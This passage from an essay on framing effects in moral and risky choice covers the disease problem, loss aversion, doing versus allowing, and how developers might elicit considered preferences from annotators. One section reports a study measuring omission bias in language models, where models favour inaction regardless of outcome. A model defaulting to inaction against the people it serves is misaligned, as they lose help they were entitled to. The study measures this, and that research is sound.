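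Bermúdez's defence fits a person who, like Macbeth, knows both descriptions and still feels drawn to each, but the 1981 respondents saw only one. A respondent who took the sure option because "saved" brought the guarantee to mind had not weighed it against the chance of saving everyone. Even a person who has considered both descriptions has to choose one programme, since the same 600 people cannot receive both. An official in this position would probably get more help from a system that explained both perspectives than from one that adopted whichever perspective the request suggested.

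### When two outcomes count as different

A simpler way to defend any inconsistent pair of answers is to deny that the outcomes are the same. If "200 people are saved" and "400 people die" are different outcomes, choosing differently in the two cases is not inconsistent. The philosophers John Broome and James Dreier have both asked when such a distinction is legitimate.

In Broome's example, Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. But given a choice between staying at home and mountaineering, he goes mountaineering, because staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences seem circular. Maurice can reply that staying at home after turning down a mountain expedition is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome. There are then four outcomes instead of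 three, and his preferences among them are not circular.

*Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, by Filipović, calls this strategy reindividuation and examines Broome's worry that it can make the requirements of rationality empty. If people may always distinguish outcomes more finely, no set of preferences can violate any requirement. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (2009), Broome raises this worry against followers of David Hume, who held that no single preference can be irrational, not even preferring the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. Moderate Humeans add that some patterns of preferences are irrational. Broome argues that they need a limit on how finely people may distinguish outcomes, and that they cannot set one without judging some preferences irrational in themselves.

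Broome counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. Maurice's appeal to cowardice may pass this test. A Humean could instead ask whether the chooser cares about the difference. Maurice's appeal would pass that test too, but so would a sincere concern with the wording itself.

In the disease problem, the wording does not change who lives or dies, so it seems a poor reason to prefer one outcome. The official's feelings might be a better reason, since Tversky and Kahneman recognise that a frame sometimes changes how people experience an outcome. They write that in such cases "the adoption of a decision frame is an ethically significant act". This matters for a patient who must live with a treatment decision, but much less when the feelings belong to one official and the decision affects 600 other people. A moral difference between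 the programmes might be a better reason, for example if the official correctly learned from the loss frame that one programme causes deaths which the other merely fails to prevent. But a frame that conveyed this would no longer be an equivalent description.

Counting one outcome as two because it can be worded in two ways would also defeat the purpose of value learning. An answer about "200 people saved" would then be evidence only about outcomes described in those words, and a developer could not use it to predict what the same person wants when a request mentions deaths.

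### Testing whether the frame only breaks a tie

The programmes in the disease problem are equally good to someone who values lives linearly, counting each additional survivor the same. The frame might then only break a tie, as a coin toss would, and a developer would not need to worry about it because nobody would mind which programme was chosen.

A researcher can test this by making the options unequal. The gamble stays the same, with a one-third chance of saving all 600 people, but the number saved by the sure option varies between questions. When that number is 180, the completed gain frame reads "180 people will be saved and 420 people will not be saved", and the loss frame reads "180 people will not die and 420 people will die". Someone who takes the sure option then gives up 20 expected lives. To find out how many expected lives people will give up to follow the loss frame, the researcher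 must also raise the number above 200, because only then does the gamble save fewer people on average than the sure option.

For each frame, the researcher estimates the switching point, the number of certain survivors at which people move from the gamble to the sure option. The framing effect is the gap between the two switching points. A consistently cautious person might switch at 180 in both frames and so show no framing effect.

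| Explanation | Switching point, gain frame | Switching point, loss frame | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives valued linearly, frame only breaks ties | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Imprecise values, with the gamble worth between 170 and 230 certain survivors | as low as 170 | as high as 230 | up to 60 |
| Prospect theory, curved value function only | about 172 | about 222 | about 50 |
| Prospect theory with distorted probabilities | about 174 | about 287 | about 113 |

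The range of 170 to 230 is an illustration. The figures for prospect theory use the median estimates from Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 paper. With the exponent of 0.88, the switching point N satisfies N^0.88 = 1/3 × 600^0.88 in the gain frame and (600 − N)^0.88 = 2/3 × 600^0.88 in the loss frame. A person who fits these formulas would choose 175 certain survivors over the gamble in the gain frame but reject 220 in the loss frame. Faced with two regions, this person could end up 45 lives worse off at each probability. The estimates are for money, so the gap for lives may differ.

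If the frame only broke ties, the framing effect would disappear when the sure option saved 199 or 201 people instead of 200. Switching points alone might hide a minority who follow the frame at any number, so the researcher should also report the share of people choosing each option at every number.

Several results with unequal averages count against a pure tie-breaking account. In the paired decisions about money, 84% took the certain $240 although the gamble was worth $250 on average. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, 78% of 77 people took a certain $30 over an 80% chance of $45, giving up $6, or a sixth of the gamble's expected value. One participant in ten played this problem for real. These people were not indifferent to risk, but each problem had only one wording, so the results don't show how much people would give up because of a change of frame. Zhou and colleagues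 did vary the wording, and shortening the descriptions still altered the framing effect when one option had a better average outcome.

Tversky and Kahneman also asked about lives lost in an epidemic. Most respondents preferred an 80% chance of losing 100 lives to a certain loss of 75, so they accepted 80 expected deaths instead of 75 to avoid a certain loss. But most preferred a 10% chance of losing 75 lives to an 8% chance of losing 100, which means 7.5 expected deaths instead of 8.

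Another version kept these smaller probabilities and changed the description. Respondents read that there was a 10% chance that a particular virus carried the disease, and no danger otherwise. If the virus did carry it, 75 people would certainly die under the first programme, and there was an 80% chance that 100 would die under the second. The overall chances were still 10% of losing 75 lives and 8% of losing 100. But most respondents now chose as if the loss of 75 lives were certain, and preferred the second programme, which had more expected deaths. The new description reversed the majority's choice even though the programmes differed in expected deaths.

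The worse choice added only half an expected death, and Tversky and Kahneman give no percentages for these questions. The two descriptions also differed in how they divided the probabilities, not in whether they mentioned survivors or deaths. The result makes it less likely that frames affect only tied choices, but a developer can't infer from it how many lives people would give up to follow a gain or loss frame. Varying the sure number in the completed disease problem would measure that directly. Even a large gap between the frames wouldn't show whether people had misjudged what they wanted or had no settled preference within that range.

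## Whether aversion to causing losses is a moral value

People who gamble in the loss frame might be acting on a moral principle. Many people think that it is worse to make someone worse off than to fail to help them, and that an official therefore needs a stronger reason to drown ten people than to leave ten people to drown. If the word "die" brings this principle to mind, a developer who trains a system to ignore the wording might also train it to ignore something people value.

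This claim does not distinguish between the wording, the reference point and the chooser's causal role. Suppose a flood threatens a hospital with 20 patients near a village of ten people. An official can save the patients, but then all ten villagers will die. The table changes one feature of this case at a time.

| What changes | One version | Other version | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
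| Wording | "20 people will be saved and 10 will not be saved" | "10 people will die and 20 will not die" | Every fact about the flood and the plan |
| Reference point | The official opens a floodgate, drowning ten villagers who were otherwise safe | The official opens the floodgate, drowning ten villagers whom the flood would have drowned anyway | The official causes the deaths |
| Causal role | The official opens the floodgate, drowning ten villagers | The official sends the only boat to the hospital, and the flood drowns ten villagers | The villagers would have died if the official had done nothing |

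Changing the wording doesn't alter the facts, as the other two changes do. Both frames of the disease problem include scientists' forecast that 600 people will die without a programme. Compared with doing nothing, none of the four programmes makes anyone worse off. The loss frame can only lead people to picture a different starting point, in which everyone survives. The philosopher Voorhoeve calls this an "imagined baseline". People who adopt that baseline are ignoring the forecast they have just read.

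A defender of the loss-frame answers could reply that people dislike losses because losses usually involve harm that somebody caused. In the late 1990s, philosophers debated the reverse possibility, that people object to causing harm because they dislike losses.

### Horowitz, Kamm and van Roojen

The debate began with Warren Quinn's defence of the Doctrine of Doing and Allowing, which holds that causing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. Quinn used two rescue cases from the philosopher Philippa Foot. In one, rescuers can save either five people from drowning or one person elsewhere, and saving the five seems right. In the other, they can reach the five only by driving over a person trapped on the road, which seems wrong. Five people live and one dies in both cases, so Quinn concluded that the moral difference depends on how the one person dies.

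Horowitz (1998), in *Philosophical intuitions and psychological theory*, argued that prospect theory can explain these intuitions without a moral distinction. When people consider killing someone, their reference point is that the person is alive, so the death is a loss. When they consider rescuing someone who is drowning, their reference point is that the person dies, so failing to rescue is only a forgone gain. Killing then seems worse because people weigh losses more heavily than gains. If this is right, intuitions about Quinn's cases reflect a general habit of evaluation and do not support his doctrine.

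The numbers fit this explanation only partly. With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, killing one person has a value of −2.25, and saving five has a value of 5^0.88, or about 4.1. The total is about +1.9, so under the theory, driving over the person on the road is the better choice. The same is true even if it saves only three. Loss aversion of that size could make people hesitate, but it wouldn't make them refuse. A larger factor for lives would fit better, but with any fixed factor, killing one person becomes acceptable once it saves enough others. With a factor of 10, that takes 14. This may not be a problem for Horowitz, since many people who accept Quinn's doctrine would also make an exception to prevent a great many deaths.

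The disease problem, which Horowitz used to support her case, is also weaker evidence than it seems. Her explanation of Foot's cases depends on loss aversion, but the loss-aversion factor cancels out in the disease problem, where the curvature of the value function explains the framing effect.

In *Moral Intuitions, Cognitive Psychology, and the Harming-Versus-Not-Aiding Distinction*, Kamm (1998) rejected Horowitz's conclusion. Colombo (2018), in *Doing, Allowing, Gains, and Losses*, reconstructs the argument from a later version in Kamm's 2007 book. Gains and losses describe how people end up, whereas harming and not aiding describe how the agent contributed to that outcome. An agent can therefore impose a loss or merely fail to prevent one. In the disease problem, the 400 deaths look like denied gains in the gain frame and unprevented losses in the loss frame. Kamm thinks people find unprevented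 losses more objectionable than denied gains, which would explain their answers. But nobody imposes the deaths in either frame, so the problem doesn't test whether people object to causing harm.

In *Reflective moral equilibrium and psychological theory*, Van Roojen (1999) questioned whether explaining an intuition justifies discarding it. He argued that Horowitz misunderstands how people reflect on their first moral judgments. Evolution may explain why people fear heights, but they can still check whether a particular drop is dangerous. Likewise, someone who learns that loss aversion strengthens their objection to killing can ask whether any good reason for the objection remains. This defence applies to judgments that people have examined, and much less to the quick answers that a developer collects from annotators.

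The flood case distinguishes the three positions. If an official sends the boat to the hospital, villagers who were alive that morning die, which is a loss, but the official doesn't cause their deaths. An official who floods a safe village does cause deaths, but a report could describe them as a forgone gain by saying that "ten villagers will not share in the benefits of the plan".

If Horowitz is right and reference points depend on the wording, people should judge the boat decision more harshly when the text stresses that the villagers were alive that morning, and the floodgate decision more leniently when they read the report's version. On Kamm's view, careful readers should still see that only the floodgate official caused deaths. She allows that phrasing can hide the morally important features of a case, so a shift in hasty answers wouldn't refute her. For van Roojen, the important evidence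 would be which judgments people still accept after learning what influenced them.

### Whether the loss frame suggests causing harm

Colombo agrees with Kamm that harming differs from losing, but thinks the wording can affect which programmes people regard as harmful. In the gain frame, programme A seems to do some good while allowing 400 deaths. In the loss frame, programme C seems to cause 400 deaths, so people gamble to avoid causing them. The framing effect would then come from people applying a real moral principle to the wrong case.

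Colombo strengthens her case by describing programme C as "killing" 400 people, whereas the original says only that they "will die". Kamm answers that the official merely allows every death in the disease problem, and that people would recognise this on reflection. Colombo objects that Kamm can say so only because she already has a definition of harming, which requires an agent to intrude on somebody's body or possessions. If philosophers are supposed to derive the definition from people's intuitions, they can't use it to dismiss the intuitions that conflict with it.

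Some readers might take "400 will die" to mean that the programme itself kills people, as a vaccine with fatal side effects would. Their answers would then be reasonable judgments about a different programme. The blog post *Harms, Benefits, and Framing Effects* (2017) summarises an argument by Dreisbach and Guevara that the usual answers fit a coherent moral view, because this wording may suggest that the deaths come about differently. A developer can prevent the misunderstanding by adding to both frames: "All deaths would result from the disease, and neither programme would harm anyone." If readers' beliefs about what causes the deaths produce the framing effect, this sentence should shrink it.

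The effect is unlikely to disappear, though. In DeKay's experiment, choices varied widely even within the gain frame, depending on which halves of the options' descriptions people read. None of those descriptions suggested that a programme killed anyone. Similar reversals occur in choices about money, where there is nobody to harm.

### Save or kill

Other experiments reword a dilemma in which the chooser clearly causes a death. In the best-known version of the trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five workmen, and pulling a lever diverts it onto a side track where it will kill one person. Petrinovich and O'Neill found in 1996 that people were more likely to agree with pulling the lever when the text described this as saving the five than when it described it as killing the one. In both versions, people knew that pulling the lever would save five and kill one, and the chooser's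 causal role was the same, so a concern about causing harm cannot by itself explain the difference.

*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. When different people saw each wording, judgments differed between positive and negative wordings by an average of 0.50 standard deviations. Small studies with weak effects seemed to be missing from the literature, and a statistical correction for this lowered the estimate to 0.22. If opinion is otherwise evenly divided, a standard conversion turns an effect of 0.50 into about 61% of people making a given judgment under one frame and 39% under the other. An effect of 0.22 becomes about 55% and 45%.

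These averages mostly reflect the disease problem. Of the 243 effects that McDonald and colleagues compared by scenario, 116 came from the original problem, 91 from modified versions, and 36 from other problems. The effect was not significantly larger when lives were at stake (0.51) than when they were not (0.43). If the framing effect came mainly from an aversion to causing deaths, one would expect a clearer difference.

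One of the meta-analysis's authors, the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, has used framing effects to challenge moral intuitions in general. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, sets out his argument:

1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances that make them unreliable, and ought to know this, the intuitions need support from other beliefs.
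2. An intuition is unreliable wherever a change of frame could alter it.
3. A change of frame could alter people's moral intuitions in a wide range of situations.
4. People ought to know this.
5. So in those situations, moral intuitions need support from other beliefs.

Demaree-Cotton replies that the important question is how often a frame determines the answer. She estimates this from the difference between the percentages of people who give the same answer in each frame. In one experiment by Haidt and Baron, a man lies about a defect to sell his car. Either 66% or 88% of people thought it worse to lie to a friend than to a stranger, depending on which case they read first. The gap is 22 points, so she counts 78% of the judgments as unaffected. Across the significant effects in her survey, an average of about 80% of judgments are unaffected, which she thinks may be reliable enough.

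McDonald and colleagues object that the gap between groups shown different frames doesn't give the probability that the frame determined a particular person's judgment. If 30% of people switch in one direction and 10% in the other, the gap is 20 points, even though the frame changes the judgments of 40%. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong therefore tested four types of moral framing effect by questioning the same people more than once.

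Demaree-Cotton also left out the disease problem and Petrinovich and O'Neill's experiment, because participants in both said what they would choose, not what is morally right. By her method, the frame determined half the answers to the 1981 disease problem. If equal numbers of people see each frame and the same option is right for everyone, 47% of the answers are wrong when that option is the gamble and 53% when it is the sure option. Both figures exceed the 45% error rate that Sinnott-Armstrong considers clearly too high, though some of the error would come from disagreement among people who read the same frame.

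Most of the experiments Demaree-Cotton reviews change the order of the cases, not the wording, but some of them concern causing harm. In two of Haidt and Baron's experiments, 80% and 66% of people who read about the omission first judged a harmful act worse than a harmful omission. Among people who read about the act first, 50% and 39% did. The order strongly affected the judgment, but many people judged the act worse in either order.

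People's views on general principles may be more stable than their judgments about cases. In a study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman, which Demaree-Cotton's survey also includes, the share of ethics PhDs who judged an act and an omission morally equal in one dilemma was 38% or 17%, depending on the order of the cases. But with either order, 56% agreed that saving people by killing someone is worse than saving them by letting someone die. A developer who wants to know whether annotators care about causing harm should ask about the principle as well as the cases.

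### Whether losses count in welfare

Loss aversion might also matter because losses make people's lives worse. Colombo describes a poll in which people wanted more money for losing a knee than for not getting a lost knee back. If losing a knee really is worse than still being without one, a system that advises patients should take this into account. If people only overestimate how bad the loss would be, the system should correct the estimate.

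Economists face the same choice when they evaluate policies for people who violate expected utility theory. They could treat these violations, including loss aversion and the others that prospect theory describes, as biases and try to work out what people would want without them. Thoma (2023), in *Merely Means Paternalist?*, calls this "CPT debiasing", after cumulative prospect theory, the 1992 version of the theory. Thoma argues that it is problematic even if expected utility theory is the right standard, prospect theory describes people accurately, and it is acceptable for policymakers to help people pursue their own goals. A developer therefore shouldn't assume that correcting someone's choices for loss aversion reveals their true preferences.

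Loss aversion describes how the person answering the question weighs outcomes, but in the disease problem other people bear the losses. Each death is the same loss to the victim whether the official reads "saved" or "die". If a developer counts every death as a loss of 2.25 units, the sure option has a loss of 400 × 2.25 = 900 units and the gamble has an expected loss of 2/3 × 600 × 2.25 = 900 units, in both frames. Giving extra weight to real losses is a possible moral position, but it doesn't justify changing the recommendation when only the wording changes.

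### Varying the causal role and the wording separately

A researcher can test whether people object to causing harm or merely respond to the words by varying the causal role and the wording independently. In one version of the flood, all 30 people will die if the official does nothing. The official can send the only boat to the village, which saves the 10 villagers but leaves the 20 patients to drown, or choose the hospital plan. Each participant reads one of four descriptions of the hospital plan.

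| | Gain frame | Loss frame |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths caused | The official opens a floodgate, sending water over the village. 20 people will be saved and 10 will not be saved. | The official opens a floodgate, sending water over the village. 10 people will die and 20 will not die. |
| Deaths not prevented | The official sends the boat to the hospital, and the flood reaches the village. 20 people will be saved and 10 will not be saved. | The official sends the boat to the hospital, and the flood reaches the village. 10 people will die and 20 will not die. |

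The description of the village plan uses the same frame. Suppose that with the boat, 85% approve of the hospital plan in the gain frame and 75% in the loss frame, and that with the floodgate, 55% and 45% approve. Causing the deaths then lowers approval by 30 points in either frame, and the loss frame lowers it by 10 points with either the boat or the floodgate.

This design also tests Horowitz's explanation. The villagers would have died without any intervention, so compared with doing nothing, their deaths are forgone gains whether the official uses the floodgate or the boat. Her account therefore predicts that people will judge the two equally. If people still object more to the floodgate, they care about something besides gains and losses. The circumstances still differ somewhat, since the floodgate may kill the villagers sooner. People may also mind less about killing someone who was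 about to die, so the researcher should repeat the test with a village that was otherwise safe.

Philosophers and psychologists have written dilemmas that suit the half of the design that varies the wording. In one from Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, a man on a pier can divert a shark from five swimmers by making loud noises, but this would send it towards a fisherman who is also in the water. The question refers either to the people saved or to the people killed. To complete the design, a researcher would add a version in which the man can save the five without sending the shark towards anyone, but only by leaving the fisherman to a different shark.

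| Result | What a developer may conclude |
|---|---|
| Only the causal role matters | People object to causing harm, so the system may give this weight in both frames |
| Only the wording matters | The answers give no evidence of a value about causing harm |
| Both matter | The system may learn the effect of the role, averaged over both frames, while the effect of the wording needs a separate justification |
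| The wording matters only when the text doesn't state the causal role | Readers are inferring the role from the wording, so the question should state it |
| Neither matters | This scenario gives no support for the principle, and the researcher should try others before rejecting it |

None of these results would justify giving different recommendations in the two frames of the disease problem. Even if people care a great deal about causing harm, the disease causes all the deaths in both. The design can show that people hold a principle, but not that it is correct.

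### Language models that prefer to do nothing

*OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models prefer inaction even when this leads to opposite outcomes. In one scenario, a deer is badly injured. In the first version, a friend is waiting for permission to kill it painlessly, and the model is asked whether to have the friend proceed. In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the model is asked whether to intervene. A model that answers "no" both times lets the deer suffer in the first version and die in the second, which Lee and colleagues call omission bias. Answering "yes" both times is action bias. A model that answers "yes" to one and "no" to the other favours the same outcome in both versions.

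They built 218 such pairs from an existing set of moral dilemmas. To find contentious cases, they had a language model answer as a utilitarian, a Kantian, a virtue ethicist, a care ethicist and a contractualist. They kept the pairs in which at least two of these perspectives consistently favoured opposite outcomes. This selection raised the average rate of omission bias in eight models from about 17% in a random sample to 30%. Rates ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B. In each of three model families, the larger model had the lower rate. Five further models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, had rates between 6% and 25%. All of these models are older than the strongest ones of late 2026.

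Lee and colleagues also tried four ways of making the eight models reason before answering.

| Instruction | Inaction in both versions | Action in both versions | Same outcome in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 30.0% | 6.2% | 63.7% |
| Think step by step | 14.0% | 14.3% | 71.7% |
| State a moral principle, then answer | 20.7% | 11.1% | 68.2% |
| Answer, argue the opposite, answer again | 40.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
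| Answer, imagine the default reversed, answer again | 56.7% | 1.3% | 42.0% |

Reasoning helped on average when it came before any answer, though some of the apparent improvement came from models that now chose action both times. When the models had to give a tentative answer first, they chose inaction more often. Lee and colleagues suggest that the later reasoning may have served to justify the first answer.

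OMIT covers only part of the diagnostic design. Its two versions, which Lee and colleagues call "frames", describe different situations, because the deer lives by default in one and dies by default in the other. The reference point and the causal role change together, so the results can't show which of them matters. The study also doesn't compare gain and loss wordings of the same situation. In addition, "no" is always the inactive answer. When Llama 3.1 8B had to imagine the reversed default, it answered "no" to both versions in 96% of pairs, which could reflect a preference for inaction or a habit of saying "no". Asking "Will you let your friend go ahead?" would make "yes" the inactive answer and separate these explanations.

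Choosing inaction twice isn't necessarily a bias, either. Somebody might refuse to order the deer's death because they don't want to cause it, yet also think they have no right to stop the friend. Lee and colleagues say their measure doesn't imply that action or inaction is morally better. The same defence is less convincing in another of their examples, in which a model advises going ahead with an operation that is already scheduled but advises against scheduling it otherwise. The patient's condition and the medical risks are the same in both cases, so the advice depends only on whether the operation is already scheduled.

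A fuller version of OMIT would ask each question with both defaults, both wordings and both meanings of "yes", making eight questions per scenario and 1,744 in total. If a model still preferred inaction across the wordings and answer formats, a developer could rule out a habit of saying "no" and a simple reaction to words such as "die". To learn whether the model was responding to harm caused or only to the default, the developer would also need pairs like the floodgate and the boat, in which the official acts in both cases and the same people would have died anyway.

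## Asking people to reconsider their answers

Most framing experiments record first reactions. A developer can collect more considered judgments by showing people both frames, explaining why they are equivalent and letting them change their answers. Kahneman and Tversky eventually used this kind of reflection to judge whether a framing effect is an error, partly because other researchers disputed that the frames were equivalent. McKenzie and colleagues quote Kahneman as saying in 2000 that the decision maker should settle the matter "after due consideration of both problems". By this standard, people who have compared the two versions and still think the difference justifies different choices are not being incoherent.

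Kahneman and Tversky were confident that few people would think so. In 1984 they wrote that respondents who see their conflicting answers are usually puzzled. These respondents still prefer a different option in each frame but also want their answers to agree. In an autobiographical essay for his 2002 Nobel Prize, Kahneman wrote that people who show framing effects "wish their minds were able to avoid them". McKenzie and colleagues point out that he and Tversky never reported how many people had this wish.

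### What people say about their own inconsistency

In *True and Pseudo Framing Effects*, Frisch (1989) gave 31 psychology students both versions of the disease problem, with other questions in between. The students rated their preference from 1 (definitely the sure option) to 10 (definitely the gamble). The average was 4.4 in the gain frame and 6.4 in the loss frame, a difference of about 0.75 standard deviations, and 65% of the students gave different ratings. Frisch then showed them the two versions together. Only 10% of the whole group said that people should treat the versions differently. Even if all of that 10% had given different ratings, about 85% of the inconsistent students thought the versions should get the same answer.

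The students did not say this about every pair of problems. When they imagined buying a beer to drink on the beach, 55% would pay a different price depending on whether it came from a fancy hotel or a run-down grocery, and 60% said that people should treat the two cases differently. Frisch called the effect in the beer problem a "pseudo" framing effect and the one in the disease problem a "true" framing effect.

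Her later experiments, from 1993, supported Kahneman and Tversky less clearly. McKenzie and colleagues report that among participants who showed the framing effect in the disease problem, 69% in one experiment and 47% in another said that people should treat the frames alike. The rest did not regard their different answers as an error.

McKenzie and colleagues ran a similar experiment with a slightly modified disease problem. Participants answered in both frames, one after the other, and 71% chose the sure option in the gain frame, compared with 55% in the loss frame. About 20% showed the framing effect individually. Everyone then saw the frames side by side, learned that only the wording differed, and rated how reasonable it was to answer them differently, from −3 to 3. The average rating was 0.4 overall, 1.3 among people who had shown the effect, and 0.1 among the rest. Kahneman says that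 people who show framing effects wish they could avoid them, but in this experiment they were more willing than the others to defend them.

Participants who had just given two different answers may have called this reasonable to defend themselves. A researcher could check for this by asking some participants to rate the principle before they make any choices. The wording of the question also matters, because a person could answer yes both to Frisch, who asked whether people *should* treat the versions alike, and to McKenzie and colleagues, who asked whether it was *reasonable* not to.

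McKenzie and colleagues also analysed only the 53% of participants who correctly answered a fairly difficult question about the arguments they read later in the experiment. The 20% who showed the effect were therefore about 11% of all participants, and the full share could have been as high as 58%, depending on how the excluded people answered. Excluding them makes sense when studying what people think once they understand the arguments, but a developer's annotators will include people who don't understand them.

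### Whether arguments change people's minds

In 1974 Slovic and Tversky proposed the understanding/acceptance principle, under which people should be more willing to accept a rational principle of choice the better they understand it. They credited the idea in spirit to the statistician Leonard Savage. Savage had violated one of his own axioms, or basic rules of rational choice, when the economist Maurice Allais gave him a pair of lottery problems. On reflection, he reversed a preference and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

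McKenzie and colleagues applied the principle to framing by giving participants in the disease experiment two arguments, one for description invariance and one for the view that people can reasonably want either to guarantee some survivors or to create a chance of saving everyone. The average ratings of reasonableness hardly changed, whether or not participants had shown the framing effect.

They found much the same with a medical treatment. Participants considered a patient whose doctor could say either that the treatment cures 80% of patients or that 20% remain sick. A pie chart showed that the two statements are equivalent. Just over half of the participants thought it was in the patient's interest to be influenced by the doctor's choice of words, and reading an argument for this view, against it or both made no significant difference. Unlike in the disease problem, this view may be right,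 because a doctor's wording can reveal the doctor's opinion of the treatment.

In a third experiment, 45% of participants rated ground beef differently when the label read "85% lean" than when it read "15% fat". When participants saw both labels together, 15% changed a rating, mostly to make the two match. Only 2% changed a rating after reading arguments on both sides. Seeing the labels together had more effect than the arguments, although the people most open to revision may have already revised before reading them.

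The share of people who violate an axiom can stay the same even when many individuals change their answers. Slovic and Tversky gave 29 people a version of Allais's problems, then an argument against whatever they had chosen, and few changed their choices. When researchers repeated the procedure with 147 people and real payments, about 41% violated the independence axiom both before and after reading the argument. But 32 of the 60 people who had violated it switched to obeying it, and 33 of the 87 who had obeyed it switched to violating it. A developer who gave annotators only the argument for obeying the axiom would have missed the switches to violating it.

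### People who choose the rule first

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked 110 people, mostly students, about six axioms. For each axiom, participants said whether they wanted a rule based on it to determine their choices between lotteries, or would rather choose for themselves. They then made 33 choices designed to tempt them to break these rules. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule they had adopted and the choices they had made. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing, and any of these decisions could determine their payment.

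| Rule | What it requires | Adopted by | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | Removing an option you didn't choose doesn't change your choice | 83% | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | If you choose A over B and B over C, you choose A over C | 83% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Independence | Mixing both lotteries with the same third lottery doesn't change your choice | 83% | 34% | 16% | 47% |
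| Dominance | You choose the lottery that gives better chances of reaching every prize level | 90% | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six axioms | | about 85% | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Opposites of the six | For example, if you choose A over B and B over C, you choose C over A | 11% | 20% | 35% | 33% |

The last three columns give shares of all conflicts, and the remaining few ended in other ways. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that nearly half of the violations were mistakes by the participants' own standards. They included the opposite rules to check whether people would defer to any rule the experimenter offered. Few people adopted these rules, and those who did were more likely to drop them than to change their choices.

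This safeguard worked less well in a further online experiment with 500 people, in which Nielsen and Rehbeck tested only independence and its opposite. Participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of conflicts, whether the rule was independence or its opposite. Many annotators also work online, so if they revise their answers after reading an explanation of description invariance, some may be following the last rule they accepted instead of correcting a mistake.

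Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) challenge the main result in *Reconsidering mistakes*, which reanalyses the data and reports a new experiment with 451 people. They conclude that people see violations as mistakes for only two of the six axioms, irrelevant alternatives and transitivity. They suggest that the other four axioms may be too complex for people to recognise a violation even when someone points it out.

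In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) dropped the opposite rules because absurd rules might make ordinary ones look better. They also used lotteries in which breaking a rule could spare someone regret, and displayed the outcomes so that participants could see this. All participants could revise their answers, including those who had never adopted the rule and those whose choices already fitted it. Herweg and colleagues counted a violation as a mistake if the person corrected it and ended up endorsing the rule, and as intentional if the person kept it and ended up rejecting the rule. About 70% of the violations clear enough to classify were intentional.

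The methods differ in what they show people. Someone shown an abstract rule beside an absurd alternative has little reason to reject the rule, but someone shown a particular choice and a good reason to break the rule may well stand by the violation. The same could happen with framing: most people would probably agree that wording shouldn't decide who lives, but some might still defend different answers after reading that one programme guarantees survivors and the other could save everyone. A developer should therefore ask about both the principle and the case.

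None of these lottery experiments tested description invariance, and all the prizes were money. In a closer parallel, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball asked people about retirement savings in several frames and then pointed out the inconsistencies in their answers. Herweg and colleagues report that, on average, people revised their choices towards the axiom.

### Time, numeracy and other remedies

Psychologists call attempts to reduce such effects debiasing. The simplest method is to have people answer in both frames, but this doesn't reliably remove the effect. In McKenzie and colleagues' experiment, where people saw both frames, the gap was 16 percentage points, compared with 50 in the 1981 data, where each person saw only one. The experiments differed in other ways, so the 34-point difference doesn't measure the benefit of seeing both frames. Frisch's students also saw both and still showed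 a clear effect.

In *Evaluating framing effects*, Druckman instead proposed using answers to the version that mentions both survivors and deaths as a baseline for measuring how far each frame moves people. This could show that one frame has more influence than the other. Whether the baseline reveals what people really want is less certain, because the wording of the combined version may also affect their answers.

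Evidence on whether extra time reduces framing effects is contradictory. Svenson and Benson found in 1993 that a 40-second deadline made the effect in the disease problem smaller. Igou and Bless found in 2007 that it was smaller when people had 35 seconds to answer than when they had 95, which suggests that people may use extra time to read more into the wording. But in an experiment with problems about an unusual infection, AIDS and leukaemia, the effect was larger under time pressure. Slowing annotators down is therefore not a reliable way to reduce framing effects.

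People with greater numeracy, the ability to work with numbers and probabilities, are less affected by framing in some judgments. In an experiment with 108 university students, each of whom saw only one frame, the less numerate half rated the sure option at 0.73 in the gain frame and −0.54 in the loss frame, on a scale from −3 to 3. The more numerate half rated it at 0.35 and −0.05, a gap about a third as large. These averages cover only the three of the five problems that showed a clear framing effect. But when the students chose between the sure option and the gamble, numeracy made no significant difference to the effect. A developer who recruits numerate annotators can expect their ratings of a single programme to vary less with framing, but not necessarily their choices between programmes.

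### Consistent answers that still depend on the frame

A more serious problem with measuring success by the share of people who give the same answer twice is that an annotator who notices the two questions are similar may repeat her first answer. She then looks like a consistent chooser, a person who would choose the same option in both frames. But if she had read the other frame first, she might have given the opposite answer both times.

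Economists use the term "coherent arbitrariness" for the related habit of sticking to an arbitrary first choice. The habit may protect people from combinations of choices that leave them worse off, but it also makes an arbitrary answer look like a settled preference.

Randomising which frame people see first reveals the problem. Suppose 70% of those who see the gain frame first initially choose the sure option, compared with 40% of those who see the loss frame first. Everyone then compares the two frames and settles on one option for both.

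| Share choosing the sure option | Gain frame first | Loss frame first | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 70% | 40% | 30 |
| Final answer, if everyone repeats the first | 70% | 40% | 30 |
| Final answer, if everyone reconsiders | 55% | 55% | 0 |
| Final answer, if 40% repeat and 60% reconsider | 61% | 49% | 12 |

Everybody's final answers are consistent in the last three rows, so only the gap between the two orders shows how much the first frame still matters. If the people who repeat their answers resemble the others, dividing the final gap by the initial gap estimates the share of people who repeat their answers, which is 12/30 = 40% in the last row. A developer needs nearly 400 people in each order for an 80% chance of detecting a final gap of 50% versus 60%.

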